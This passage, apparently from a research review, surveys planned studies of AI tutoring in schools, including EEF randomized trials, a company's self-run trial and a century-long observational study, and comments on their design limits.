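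- In November 2026, the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* invited English schools to join randomized trials in spring and summer 2027. They will involve up to 51, 63 and 20 schools. One compares guided AI, standard AI and no AI for science revision, and tests pupils unaided one to two weeks later.
- Alpha1 AI (2025), which sells an AI tutor, announced that it had begun a five-year randomized trial with 50,000 pupils. The company is testing its own product, though it plans to collaborate with universities on independent evaluation.
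- Etchie and Taiwo (2026), in *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School*, propose randomizing classes or schools, or staggering the introduction of an AI that gives hints instead of answers, and following pupils beyond high school.
- American Institutes for Research's *AIR Launches the AI Century Study* (2026) announces a 100-year study of American children growing up with AI. It will observe families without assigning them to use AI or avoid it, so it will have difficulty separating AI's effects from those of everything else that changes over a century.

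The Stanford lab is still preparing its centaur evaluations, and Gan and Gan's staggered trial is only a proposal. None of these plans includes organizations that hand their decisions to AI, with or without a human veto.
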